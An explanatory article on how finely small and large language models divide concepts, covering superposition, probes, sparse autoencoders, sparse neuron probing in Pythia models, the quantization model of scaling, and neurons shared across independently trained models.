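# Concept granularity in small and large language models

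## What it means for one model's concepts to be coarser than another's

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers often train these models in families that share a design and much of their training data but differ in size. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, and within one family it can range from under a hundred million to many billions. Larger models generally predict text better, but it is less clear how their concepts differ from those of smaller models. One part of that question is concept granularity, which is how finely a model's internal features divide the cases that fall under a concept such as "French text" or "false statement".

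For example, a word may be in all capitals because it is an abbreviation, because it names a constant in code, or because someone is shouting online. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a small model might have one coarse representation of "all capitals", while a larger model might have separate neurons for the separate reasons. The larger model might instead keep the coarse concept, or group the same texts by features that have little to do with capitals.

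### Activations and features

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. If the list has 1,000 entries, the activations for one token are a point in a space with 1,000 axes, and we can describe directions in that space. Larger models usually have longer lists.

A concept here is a property of the input that a person could name. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to a concept. The number w·x measures how strongly a direction w is present in activations x, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts as directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard it as a useful approximation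 that holds in some settings, since some concepts seem to lie along curves instead.

Papers differ in how they use "feature" and "concept". Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for the property of the text itself. Barez and colleagues count any reusable unit of information as a concept, including units for which people have no word. By this wider definition, the distinctions that a larger model draws inside "capital letters" need not be abbreviation, constant, shouting, or anything else with a name.

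Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features point opposite ways on a single axis. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive h signals the first concept and a negative h the second. If both are present, they cancel and h is 0, the same as when neither is present. If each concept appears independently in a fraction p of inputs, this error occurs in p² of them, or one input in 10,000 when p is 1%, so rare concepts can share a dimension with few errors. Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, at angles of 120 degrees. An input with one active feature gives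 a reading of 1 along that feature's direction and −½ along the other two, so discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer.

Overlap between features still causes interference, and the minimum overlap depends on the number of dimensions. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. With 3,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 6,000, or a typical overlap of about 0.026 per pair. With 2,000 dimensions, the minimum is 1,500 and the typical overlap is about 0.013. A wider model can therefore hold the same features with less interference, or more features with the same interference.

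The extra room in larger models is a fairly weak reason to expect finer features in them. It could just as well be used for concepts that the smaller model lacked altogether, or for cleaner versions of the old ones. Barez and colleagues also point out that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, because neurons that respond to several concepts can arise in other ways.

### Five things that can happen to a concept

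Comparing two models calls for a definition of "finer" that does not depend on how either network looks inside. Partitions provide one. Take a collection of inputs. A partition sorts them into cells so that every input belongs to exactly one cell. A model's features give rise to a partition if one puts two inputs in the same cell whenever the same features respond to both. (Features respond by degrees, so somebody has to choose a threshold for "responds", and a different threshold can move the borders.)

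One partition is finer than another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other. Sorting playing cards by suit is finer than sorting them by color, but neither sorting by suit nor sorting by rank is finer than the other. A smaller model's concepts are coarser than a larger model's if the smaller model groups together every pair of inputs that the larger model groups together.

Now suppose that a small model has a cell for text in capitals, which holds "NASA", the constant `MAX_SIZE` and the outburst "GO AWAY". A larger model can relate to the small model's cells in five ways. (The row on merging needs a small model with slightly different cells.)

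| Outcome | Smaller model | Larger model | Do the new cells add up to the old ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | One cell for text in capitals | The same cell | Yes |
| Divided | One cell for text in capitals | Separate cells for abbreviations, code constants and shouting | Yes, by joining the three |
| Merged | One cell for single words in capitals, another for whole lines in capitals | One cell for both | No |
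| Added | One cell for capitals; "sUrE yOu DiD" falls in with ordinary text | The same cell for capitals, and a new one for mockery in alternating case | Yes |
| Cut across | One cell for capitals, another for lower case | One cell for angry text ("GO AWAY", "go away!!!"), one for names in code (`MAX_SIZE`, `max_size`), one for the rest | No |

Researchers usually say "splitting" when several narrower features replace a coarse one and together cover the same cases. Here, "reorganization" means that the new groups cut across the old ones. The two are easy to confuse because in both, the larger model ends up with a feature for shouting. A researcher who tests the larger model only on text in capitals cannot tell them apart, because the difference shows on lower-case text. After splitting, the shouting feature does not respond to "go away!!!", and the three narrow features together pick out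 exactly the text that the old capitals feature did. After reorganization, the shouting feature responds to "go away!!!" as well as to shouting in capitals, and no combination of the new features picks out exactly the text in capitals.

Adding a cell is strictly a form of division, because a partition covers every input and the inputs that the small model had no feature for all belong to one large remainder cell. It has its own row because nothing in the small model responded to alternating case, so there was no feature to split.

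Counting cells does not show which model is finer, because two models can have the same number of cells and group snippets differently. The three snippets in capitals can form five partitions: all together, all apart, and three in which two snippets share a cell. A model that groups "NASA" with `MAX_SIZE` (perhaps as technical writing) and a model that groups "NASA" with "GO AWAY" (as things people say aloud) have two cells each, but neither partition is finer than the other. The comparison can also vary by concept. One model could split another's concept of capitals, keep its concept of French and regroup its insults, so "finer" is usually a claim about one concept at a time.

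These differences start to matter for values when someone writes a rule. Suppose a forum operator gives the small model the rule that text in capitals is rude and should be toned down. As long as capitals form one cell, the rule settles every case the model can tell apart. For a model that separates abbreviations, constants and shouting, the same rule doesn't specify whether all three count as rude, because the operator never had to decide. "Be honest" and "do no harm" can be under-specified in the same way. The problem is worse if the larger model has reorganized the cases, because the rule's central term then no longer matches any set of cells. Inspecting the larger model doesn't determine how the rule should apply either. Barez and colleagues observe that understanding how a model refuses requests does not indicate what the model should value.

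### Probes

Researchers can't observe a model's cells directly, so they estimate them. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a concept is present. A researcher collects texts labeled "shouting" and "not shouting", runs them through the model, records the activations x, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for shouting and low for everything else. The weights form a direction, so a linear probe yields a candidate feature for a concept the researcher named in advance.

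The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three shouted texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two calm texts scores of 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six shouted-calm pairs correctly, missing only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, or 0.17 in this example.

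What a probe detects depends heavily on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians. If the negatives are all names of other people, the probe may detect a feature for anything political. If they are random words, it may detect a feature for people. Likewise, a probe for shouting that is trained on shouted texts and ordinary lower-case prose may learn to detect only capitals. To avoid this, Wu and Wei use minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the words that determine the label, such as a true statement that someone served in the US Army and a false one that substitutes the Marine Corps.

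A feature's errors can also indicate its granularity. Precision is the share of a feature's responses that fall on real instances of the concept, and recall is the share of real instances that it responds to. If a feature for capital letters is tested as a feature for shouting, it will have high recall because it catches most of the shouting, but low precision because it also responds to a lot else. Gurnee and colleagues take that pattern as a hint that the feature is coarser than the concept under test, and the opposite pattern as a hint that it is finer. Low precision is only a hint of coarseness, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things also has low precision.

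A high probe score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers test for use by intervening, for instance by adding a steering vector, a direction in the activations that pushes the model's behavior toward or away from a concept. A probe can also score low when the information is present. In the example of two features on one axis, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear reading captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a reading that sets negative values to zero becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer.

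### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no list of concepts. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, use a formula that amounts to this:

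x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the SAE's copy of it. Each dᵢ is the direction the SAE has learned for dictionary entry i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that entry is active on this input. The constant b shifts the whole sum. F is the number of entries, or dictionary width. The SAE computes each strength as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero.

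Left to itself, a large dictionary could produce an excellent copy by using thousands of entries at once, and none of them would mean much. Training therefore minimizes two things together, averaged over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The left-hand part measures how far the copy is from the original. The right-hand part adds a penalty for every active entry, in proportion to its strength and the length of its direction. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Raising λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the copy less accurate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active entries instead.

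The sparsity penalty can make a model's features look finer than they are. Suppose a model represents capitals and anger as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and "GO AWAY" activates both with strength 1. If the SAE uses a separate dictionary entry for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it uses a single entry that points along the sum of the two directions, the penalty is √2, about 1.41, and the reconstruction is equally good. When an SAE has a spare entry, the penalty therefore favors using it for "angry capitals", even though the model has no separate feature for that, and leaving the general capitals entry inactive on exactly those texts. Shi and colleagues describe the general form of this effect, which researchers call absorption.

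### Model size, dictionary width and number of labels

Model size, dictionary width and the number of labels can each make "capital letters" look finer when the other two are held fixed. Only model size is a property of the model under study, since the other two are part of the method used to measure its concepts.

The researcher chooses the width of a dictionary, though it is easy to mistake for a property of the model. The number of features in the model is unknown, and Shi and colleagues use separate symbols for the two quantities. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the same layer of the same model. If the narrowest had one entry for capitals and the widest had three, the model would still be the same. The wider dictionary might have revealed distinctions already present in the model, or it might have introduced them. Shi and colleagues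 describe a constructed case in which the data come from two clusters, but a dictionary with 1,000 entries achieves a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of values of λ.

The number of labels used to train a probe can also make one model's concepts look coarser than another's. Wu and Wei train probes on between 32 and a million labels. A probe that fails to separate shouting from abbreviations with 32 labels may succeed on the same activations with a million. More labels help the probe find the best available direction, but they cannot add information that the activations lack. If researchers probe a small model with few labels and a large model with many, the concept will look sharper in the large model, and they may attribute the difference to the model rather than the labels.

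The obvious remedy is to measure both models with the same instrument, but this is hard to do. Researchers commonly set dictionary width as a multiple of the number of activations. If the multiple is eight, a model with 1,000 activations gets 8,000 dictionary entries and a model with 4,000 gets 32,000, so the larger model's concepts may look finer only because its dictionary is four times as wide. Giving both models 8,000 entries makes the larger model's concepts look too coarse if it has more features to fit in. Trying several widths on each model is probably the best option. Linear probes have a milder version of the problem. A probe has one weight per activation, or 3,584 weights for a model with 7 billion parameters in Wu and Wei's study, so a probe on a model with more activations has more weights to fit from the same labels.

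## Single neurons in models from 70 million to 30 billion parameters

The most direct place to look for a feature is a single neuron. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between tokens and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. An MLP layer computes many weighted sums of its input and applies the same nonlinear function to each sum separately. Each result is the activation of one neuron. Because of this function, concepts that share a neuron tend to interfere with each other, which is some reason to expect individual neurons to represent recognizable concepts.

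Neurons also avoid the problem of dictionary width, because the model's design fixes their number. That number still grows with model size. In the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, it rises from 12,288 at 70 million parameters to 524,288 at 6.9 billion.

The claim that neurons split as models grow goes back at least to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They trained models of up to about 50 billion parameters with a nonlinear function that makes neurons easier to interpret, and in several cases a neuron in a small model seemed to become several neurons in a larger one. For example, one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f) seemed to split into neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal. Another neuron, for words that exist in English but are German in context, seemed to split into neurons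 for single words, such as the German "die". They had not investigated this pattern in detail. Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea on many more concepts a year later.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary probe can put some weight on every activation. Gurnee and colleagues instead trained sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons from one layer. A probe for French text will do well with k = 1 if a single neuron picks out French, but it needs a much larger k if the model spreads the concept over 50 neurons. They probed for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, all trained on the same texts in the same order. The concepts included human and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, capitalization and facts about people.

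Trying every combination of neurons is impractical because a single layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 16,384 neurons, which form 134 million pairs alone. To compare model sizes, the researchers first kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They then trained a series of probes, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time, to reduce the number of neurons, k, from 256 to 1. For each model, they report the layer with the best score.

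The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe's F1 score is 1 if the probe is perfect and low if either precision or recall is low. A separate comparison of ways to pick the neurons averaged F1 over models and concepts. The best single neuron reached about 0.83, the best eight reached about 0.9, and a randomly chosen neuron reached 0.57.

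Splitting would lower these scores at small k. Suppose that 50% of capitalized tokens are abbreviations, 30% are constants in code and 20% are shouting. A small model with one neuron for capitals scores 1 at k = 1. If a larger model has replaced that neuron with three narrower ones, its best single neuron is the one for abbreviations, which has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is therefore 0.67, and the probe needs k = 3 to get back to 1. The coarse concept looks less sparse in the larger model, although no information has been lost. If the larger model has instead kept the capitals neuron and added the three narrow ones, the score at k = 1 stays at 1.

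### Which concepts moved onto single neurons

How model size affected the number of neurons needed depended on the type of concept. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupations. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number at every size. For some of the simplest properties of the text, from a collection that includes capitals, digits and leading spaces, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

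Gurnee and colleagues say that some features "split into finer grained features" as models grow, but they did not measure a split for any particular concept. Their example, the conjecture about capital letters, describes what a larger model might have, and they leave a closer study of splitting to future work. The evidence for splitting in their data is the decline in sparsity for simple text properties, which splitting would produce.

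The larger model could also lack a capitals neuron for reasons other than splitting. It might spread the concept over several neurons that it also uses for unrelated things, which is superposition rather than splitting. Or a capitals neuron might be unnecessary. When Gurnee and colleagues failed to find sparse representations of prefixes and suffixes, they reasoned that these are properties of single tokens, so the information is already in the list of numbers that initially represents each token. Whether a token is in capitals is also a property of the token alone, so the same explanation could apply.

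The method favors larger models because they have more neurons to choose from. The best of 524,288 neurons will tend to fit a given label better than the best of 12,288, even if both models organize their concepts in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues scored the probes on held-out text, which guards against overfitting but does not remove this advantage. Some of the apparent gain for facts and programming languages may come from this advantage. The decline for simple text properties occurred despite it, which makes that result somewhat more interesting.

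The number of neurons that respond at once can help distinguish a concept split into narrower ones from a concept in superposition. If a model represents "athlete" through separate neurons for separate sports, only one of them should respond to any given athlete. In superposition, several neurons respond together and their sum identifies the concept. This test fails for concepts that are combinations of others. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, and all three would respond at once without superposition.

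Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent particular kinds of athletes. But when they averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most of the neurons responded to anything connected with a sport, including its players. The apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canadian things in general. Each of these neurons groups some athletes with other words and not with other athletes, so the neurons do not divide the concept "athlete" into parts. This resembles reorganization, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report what a smaller model has in place of these neurons, so it is not evidence of a change with model size.

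They also looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, using true and false completions of factual sentences. Sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept rising as the probes used more neurons, and reached 90% in the best layer at about 1,024. They suspect that even this probe detected something like how unexpected a completion was, rather than whether it was false. Single neurons are thus a poor guide to how finely these models represent truth, and probes that can use any number of neurons are better suited to studying it.

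### Neurons broader or narrower than their labels

Gurnee and colleagues looked more closely at two neurons in the 6.9-billion-parameter model whose precision and recall differed sharply. They found the first with a probe for passive verbs. It had high recall and low precision, which suggests a neuron broader than its label. It responded to every passive verb they examined, but also to neighboring prepositions and some past participles outside passive clauses. They found the second with a probe for verbs in general. It had low recall and high precision, which suggests a neuron narrower than its label. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs or several other types. Neither neuron matched a standard grammatical category, and the second has no simple name.

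Superposition can produce the same scores as breadth. All the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found had higher recall than precision, but none represented a broader concept. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. In the model with 1 billion parameters, they found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and much else. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed, because the other phrases that activate one of the neurons rarely activate the other two.

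To decide between the two explanations, a researcher has to check what else the neuron responds to. The neuron is probably broad if the other cases are related to the label, and probably serves several concepts if they are not. Whether cases are related is a matter of judgment, as Gurnee and colleagues concede. Most people would agree that a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is a cutlery neuron, and that dice and poetry are separate concepts, but many cases are less clear.

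The scores can also make a broad neuron look narrow. In a test on scientific papers, a neuron for titles had an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings. The F1 was high because the negative examples included few headings. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens from titles and 1,000 random other tokens, of which three come from section headings. A neuron that responds to both titles and headings makes only three errors, for a precision of 99.7%. In whole papers, where headings have more tokens than titles, its precision as a title neuron is below 50%.

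### Removing one French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a neuron affects the model's output by setting it to zero for every token (ablation) and measuring how much the loss rose, meaning how much worse the model became at predicting each next token. In the model with 70 million parameters, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

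The effect was thus 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, but they fit the idea that predicting French is spread over more neurons in the larger model. This could happen through splitting, with separate neurons for French verbs, French legal phrases and so on. The larger model might also have several neurons that respond to French in general, so that the others compensate when one is removed. Or it might predict French mostly from specific phrases and rely less on identifying the language.

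Ablating groups of neurons could show whether the concept has split or the neurons are redundant. If the concept has split, removing the neuron for French verbs should worsen predictions around verbs and little else. If the neurons are redundant, removing any one should have little effect, but removing all of them should worsen predictions throughout French text. Gurnee and colleagues report only single ablations for the French neurons. They suggest redundancy as one explanation for a similar result with neurons for people's gender and occupation, where ablating one neuron had very little effect on the model's answers.

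### The quantization model

To explain why some concepts stay the same while others become sparser, Gurnee and colleagues combine splitting with a theory from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. The theory sets out to explain why the loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, while particular abilities often appear abruptly. It makes three assumptions:

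- What a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta, such as a fact or a simple skill. A model has either learned a quantum or not.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn them in order of usefulness. A larger model gets further down the same list.
- The frequency with which text calls for a quantum falls as a power law along the list. The k-th quantum is useful on a fraction p of samples, with p proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

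If each missing quantum adds the same loss wherever it is needed, a model that has learned the first n quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to the sum of p over the remaining quanta. That sum is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the avoidable loss is roughly proportional to 1/N^α.

Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from six Pythia models, leaving out the largest, which did not fit the curve. With that value, a model with ten times the parameters would learn ten times as many quanta, and the last one it learns would be about 12 times rarer (10^1.083 ≈ 12) than the last one the smaller model learned. The extra quanta would reduce the avoidable loss by only 17%.

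The theory implies that larger models keep what smaller models have learned and add rarer things. That would explain why parts of speech look the same at every size, since even the smallest model has learned them, while facts about people get their own neurons only in larger models. A new quantum can also make a concept finer. For example, "constant in Python code" is a rarer concept than "capitals", and a model that learns it can make a new distinction. But the theory doesn't explain why the general capitals feature would disappear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore add splitting as an opposing force, to account for common concepts that become less sparse.

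The evidence for the theory is good on artificial data and weaker on language. Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small tasks, some much more frequent than others. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, they found tokens whose loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this by assuming that most predictions draw on several quanta, but with that assumption it could fit almost any curve.

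Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped tokens whose losses would respond similarly to changes in the model's parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08, and they estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Because the method requires a lot of computation, they did not apply it to larger models, so the results do not show whether larger models have the same quanta. They raise the possibility that scaling "totally changes what networks learn" instead of adding to it.

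*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several explanations of the smooth fall in loss besides the quantization model. In one, models resolve a continuous surface underlying the data. A larger model would then draw all its distinctions a little more finely, with no fixed list of units to learn. Both accounts predict a power law, so the loss curve alone can't show which is right.

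### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons with similar activations in models that different groups had trained independently. They called these Rosetta neurons. The method needs no labels. If two of these models both have a neuron for JavaScript, the concept probably comes from the data and not from an accident of training.

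They ran two models of about the same size on the same 10 million tokens of text. To compare models that tokenize text differently, they split the text only at token boundaries both models share and averaged each neuron's activations over each piece. They calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a match only if each correlates most strongly with the other. For example, if neuron A in the first model correlates most strongly with neuron B in the second, at 0.8, but B correlates at 0.9 with another neuron in the first model, A has no match.

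They repeated this for pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Over this range, the average number of neurons rises from about 40,000 to 2 million. The number of matches R followed a power law in the number of neurons x:

R = c · x^a

Here c is a constant that depends on the families, and the exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If a is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about 4 times as many shared neurons (10^0.6), so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls to about 40% of what it was. Over the whole range, the number of neurons grows 50-fold and the number of shared neurons grows about 10-fold, so the fraction falls to about a fifth of its starting value.

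A larger model has more neurons, so some of the growth in matches might have come from chance. Dravid and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to untrained networks with random parameters, and found very few matches and no consistent trend with size. They then tested trained models with one model's activations shuffled, so that each neuron kept its usual range of values but no longer lined up with the same text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The growth therefore depends on what the models have learned. The exponent stayed in a similar range when they relaxed the matching rule or required a neuron to recur in three families.

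Image models also showed exponents between 0.5 and 0.7, except for DINOv3, which showed no clear trend. DINOv3's training constrains its intermediate activations, so the growth of shared neurons seems to depend on a model's training as well as its size.

More shared neurons could mean either finer concepts or more concepts. If two small models share one neuron for capitals and two large models share three narrower ones, the number of shared neurons rises by two. It also rises by two if the large models keep the capitals neuron and learn two unrelated concepts. The study matched neurons only between models of about the same size, so it did not trace a neuron from a small model to its counterparts in a larger one.

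### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons. The features have a fixed ranking, and the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which compares how much of the variation in its best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that three quarters of the variation comes from the feature. The network divides up isolation so as to maximize

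w₁ · log(1 + s₁) + w₂ · log(1 + s₂) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the importances. The scores may add up to at most κN, where N is now the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm reflects diminishing returns. Cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps a lot, and cleaning up a nearly pure one helps little.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. The value of a little more isolation for the feature at rank r is w/(1 + s), so 1 + s has to be proportional to importance. This gives

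s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest. Putting this back into the limit on total isolation shows that r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If neurons match across models whenever their feature is isolated enough, the number of matches grows at the same rate. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

With β = 2 and κ = 1, the numbers are easy to work out:

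| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank r₀ | 101 | 1,001 |
| Features with an isolation score of at least 3 | 50 | 500 |
| Isolation score of feature 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| Isolation score of feature 100 | 0.02 | 99 |
| Isolation score of feature 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

A network with 100 times as many neurons has 10 times as many clean features. Feature 100 is barely visible in any one neuron of the smaller network, but in the larger network one neuron represents almost nothing else. It is the same feature in both networks, and the larger one mixes it less with others. No feature in this model ever splits, so the power law is compatible with concepts never splitting.

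The power law on its own is a weak test of the theory, because any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1. Dravid and colleagues ran their matching procedure on simulated networks built according to the theory and recovered the expected exponents. This shows that the procedure works as intended, but not that real models follow the theory. The quantization model also uses a power law, but its exponent of 1.083, estimated from Pythia, describes how fast the frequency of quanta falls. If importance fell equally fast, the number of shared neurons would grow with an exponent of 0.92. But importance also depends on how much a feature helps when it is present, so the two estimates need not agree.

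### More selective neurons and finer concepts

The capacity model also predicts that as models grow, the clean neurons will become cleaner while the rest stay mixed. This prediction is harder to satisfy by fitting a parameter than the first. Dravid and colleagues tested it by measuring how much each neuron raises or lowers the likelihood of each possible next token. They calculated the excess kurtosis of these effects, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, and zero when the effects follow a bell curve. Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero for the other neurons.

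A neuron can become more selective either because it stops responding to unrelated concepts or because its concept becomes narrower. Excess kurtosis rises in both cases, but only the second makes the neuron finer. For example, a neuron that used to respond to both capitals and "prime factors", and now responds only to capitals, is cleaner but no finer. Excess kurtosis also depends on breadth when neurons are already clean. It is about 5 for a neuron that raises 10% of the vocabulary equally and has no effect on the rest, and about 95 for one that does the same for 1%. A clean neuron for French, which makes thousands of tokens more likely, would therefore look less selective than a clean neuron for one hexadecimal digit.

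For image models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. In larger models, a larger fraction of shared neurons passed this test, and a smaller fraction of the others did. The test comes closer to measuring whether a neuron responds to only one feature, but the result depends on how broad a feature can be. In an example from Dravid and colleagues, a unit that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals but two at the level of species.

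To learn more about what the shared neurons represent, the researchers collected the 20 passages that most activated each one in Pythia and sorted them by source. As model size increased, a larger share of the passages came from code and mathematics, relative to how common these are in the data, and a smaller share came from general prose and conversation. Randomly chosen neurons without a match showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the larger models' shift was not due to seeing more code. Qwen2.5 showed the same trend.

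This fits the quantization model, in which larger models learn more of the rare material. It would also fit splitting, if the new neurons for code had replaced a broader one. A single-neuron test gives weak evidence about which is more likely. Dravid and colleagues took one shared neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that seemed to respond to JavaScript, and used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. It did so almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer also responded to JavaScript, but it responded to a wider range of web programming, including a lot of PHP, and scored only 0.09, against 0.06 for random selection.

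The same layer contains a narrow JavaScript neuron and a broader, less tidy one for web code, so a narrow neuron can apparently exist alongside a broader one that covers the same cases. If this is typical, larger models more often add fine distinctions to coarse ones than replace the coarse ones. But two neurons in one model are weak evidence for this, and Dravid and colleagues do not report whether a smaller Pythia model has only the broad neuron.

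A direct test of splitting would have to start from a particular neuron in a small model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest training a sparse probe to predict a coarse neuron's activation from the sum of a few finer ones. One-to-one matching would not work, because if a capitals neuron has split into three, it can be matched with at most one of them. The test would also have to include lower-case text, to tell splitting from reorganization. It would still cover only concepts that have neurons of their own. Dravid and colleagues point out that some of what models share may lie in combinations of neurons, which one-to-one matching cannot find.

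## Larger feature dictionaries for one and the same model

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons, which single-neuron methods miss. When researchers train an autoencoder with a wider dictionary on the same model's activations, several narrower features often replace a broad one. This is called "feature splitting", a term that comes from work on sparse autoencoders. The model does not change, but a larger model with finer concepts would also show several narrower features in place of a broad one.

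### One base64 entry becomes three, then many

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In a dictionary of 512 entries, a single entry responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096 entries, three entries together covered roughly the same text. In a dictionary of 16,384 entries, many more responded to base64.

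One of the three responded mostly to letters in base64. Another responded mostly to digits and predicted nearly the same next tokens as the first, except that it made digits less likely. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third had no obvious pattern until they noticed that it was especially active on the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. It turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction few researchers would have thought to probe for.

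In a group of entries for technical writing, Bricken and colleagues linked entries from different dictionaries if they were active on similar tokens. Some fine entries descended from several coarse ones, so the entries did not form a tree. This is probably because some fine entries represent a word in a particular context. A narrow dictionary may have one entry for "the" and another for mathematical prose, while a wider one has an entry for "the" in mathematical prose. One of their wider dictionaries had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

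Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would return. If they are right, a narrow dictionary summarizes this set by merging similar features, and a wider one reveals features the model already contained.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

The same thing happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million entries, two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of entries about earthquakes. The smallest had nothing similar, so these entries had not split off from any of its entries.

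Even the widest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five entries most active on the last token. The model then described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

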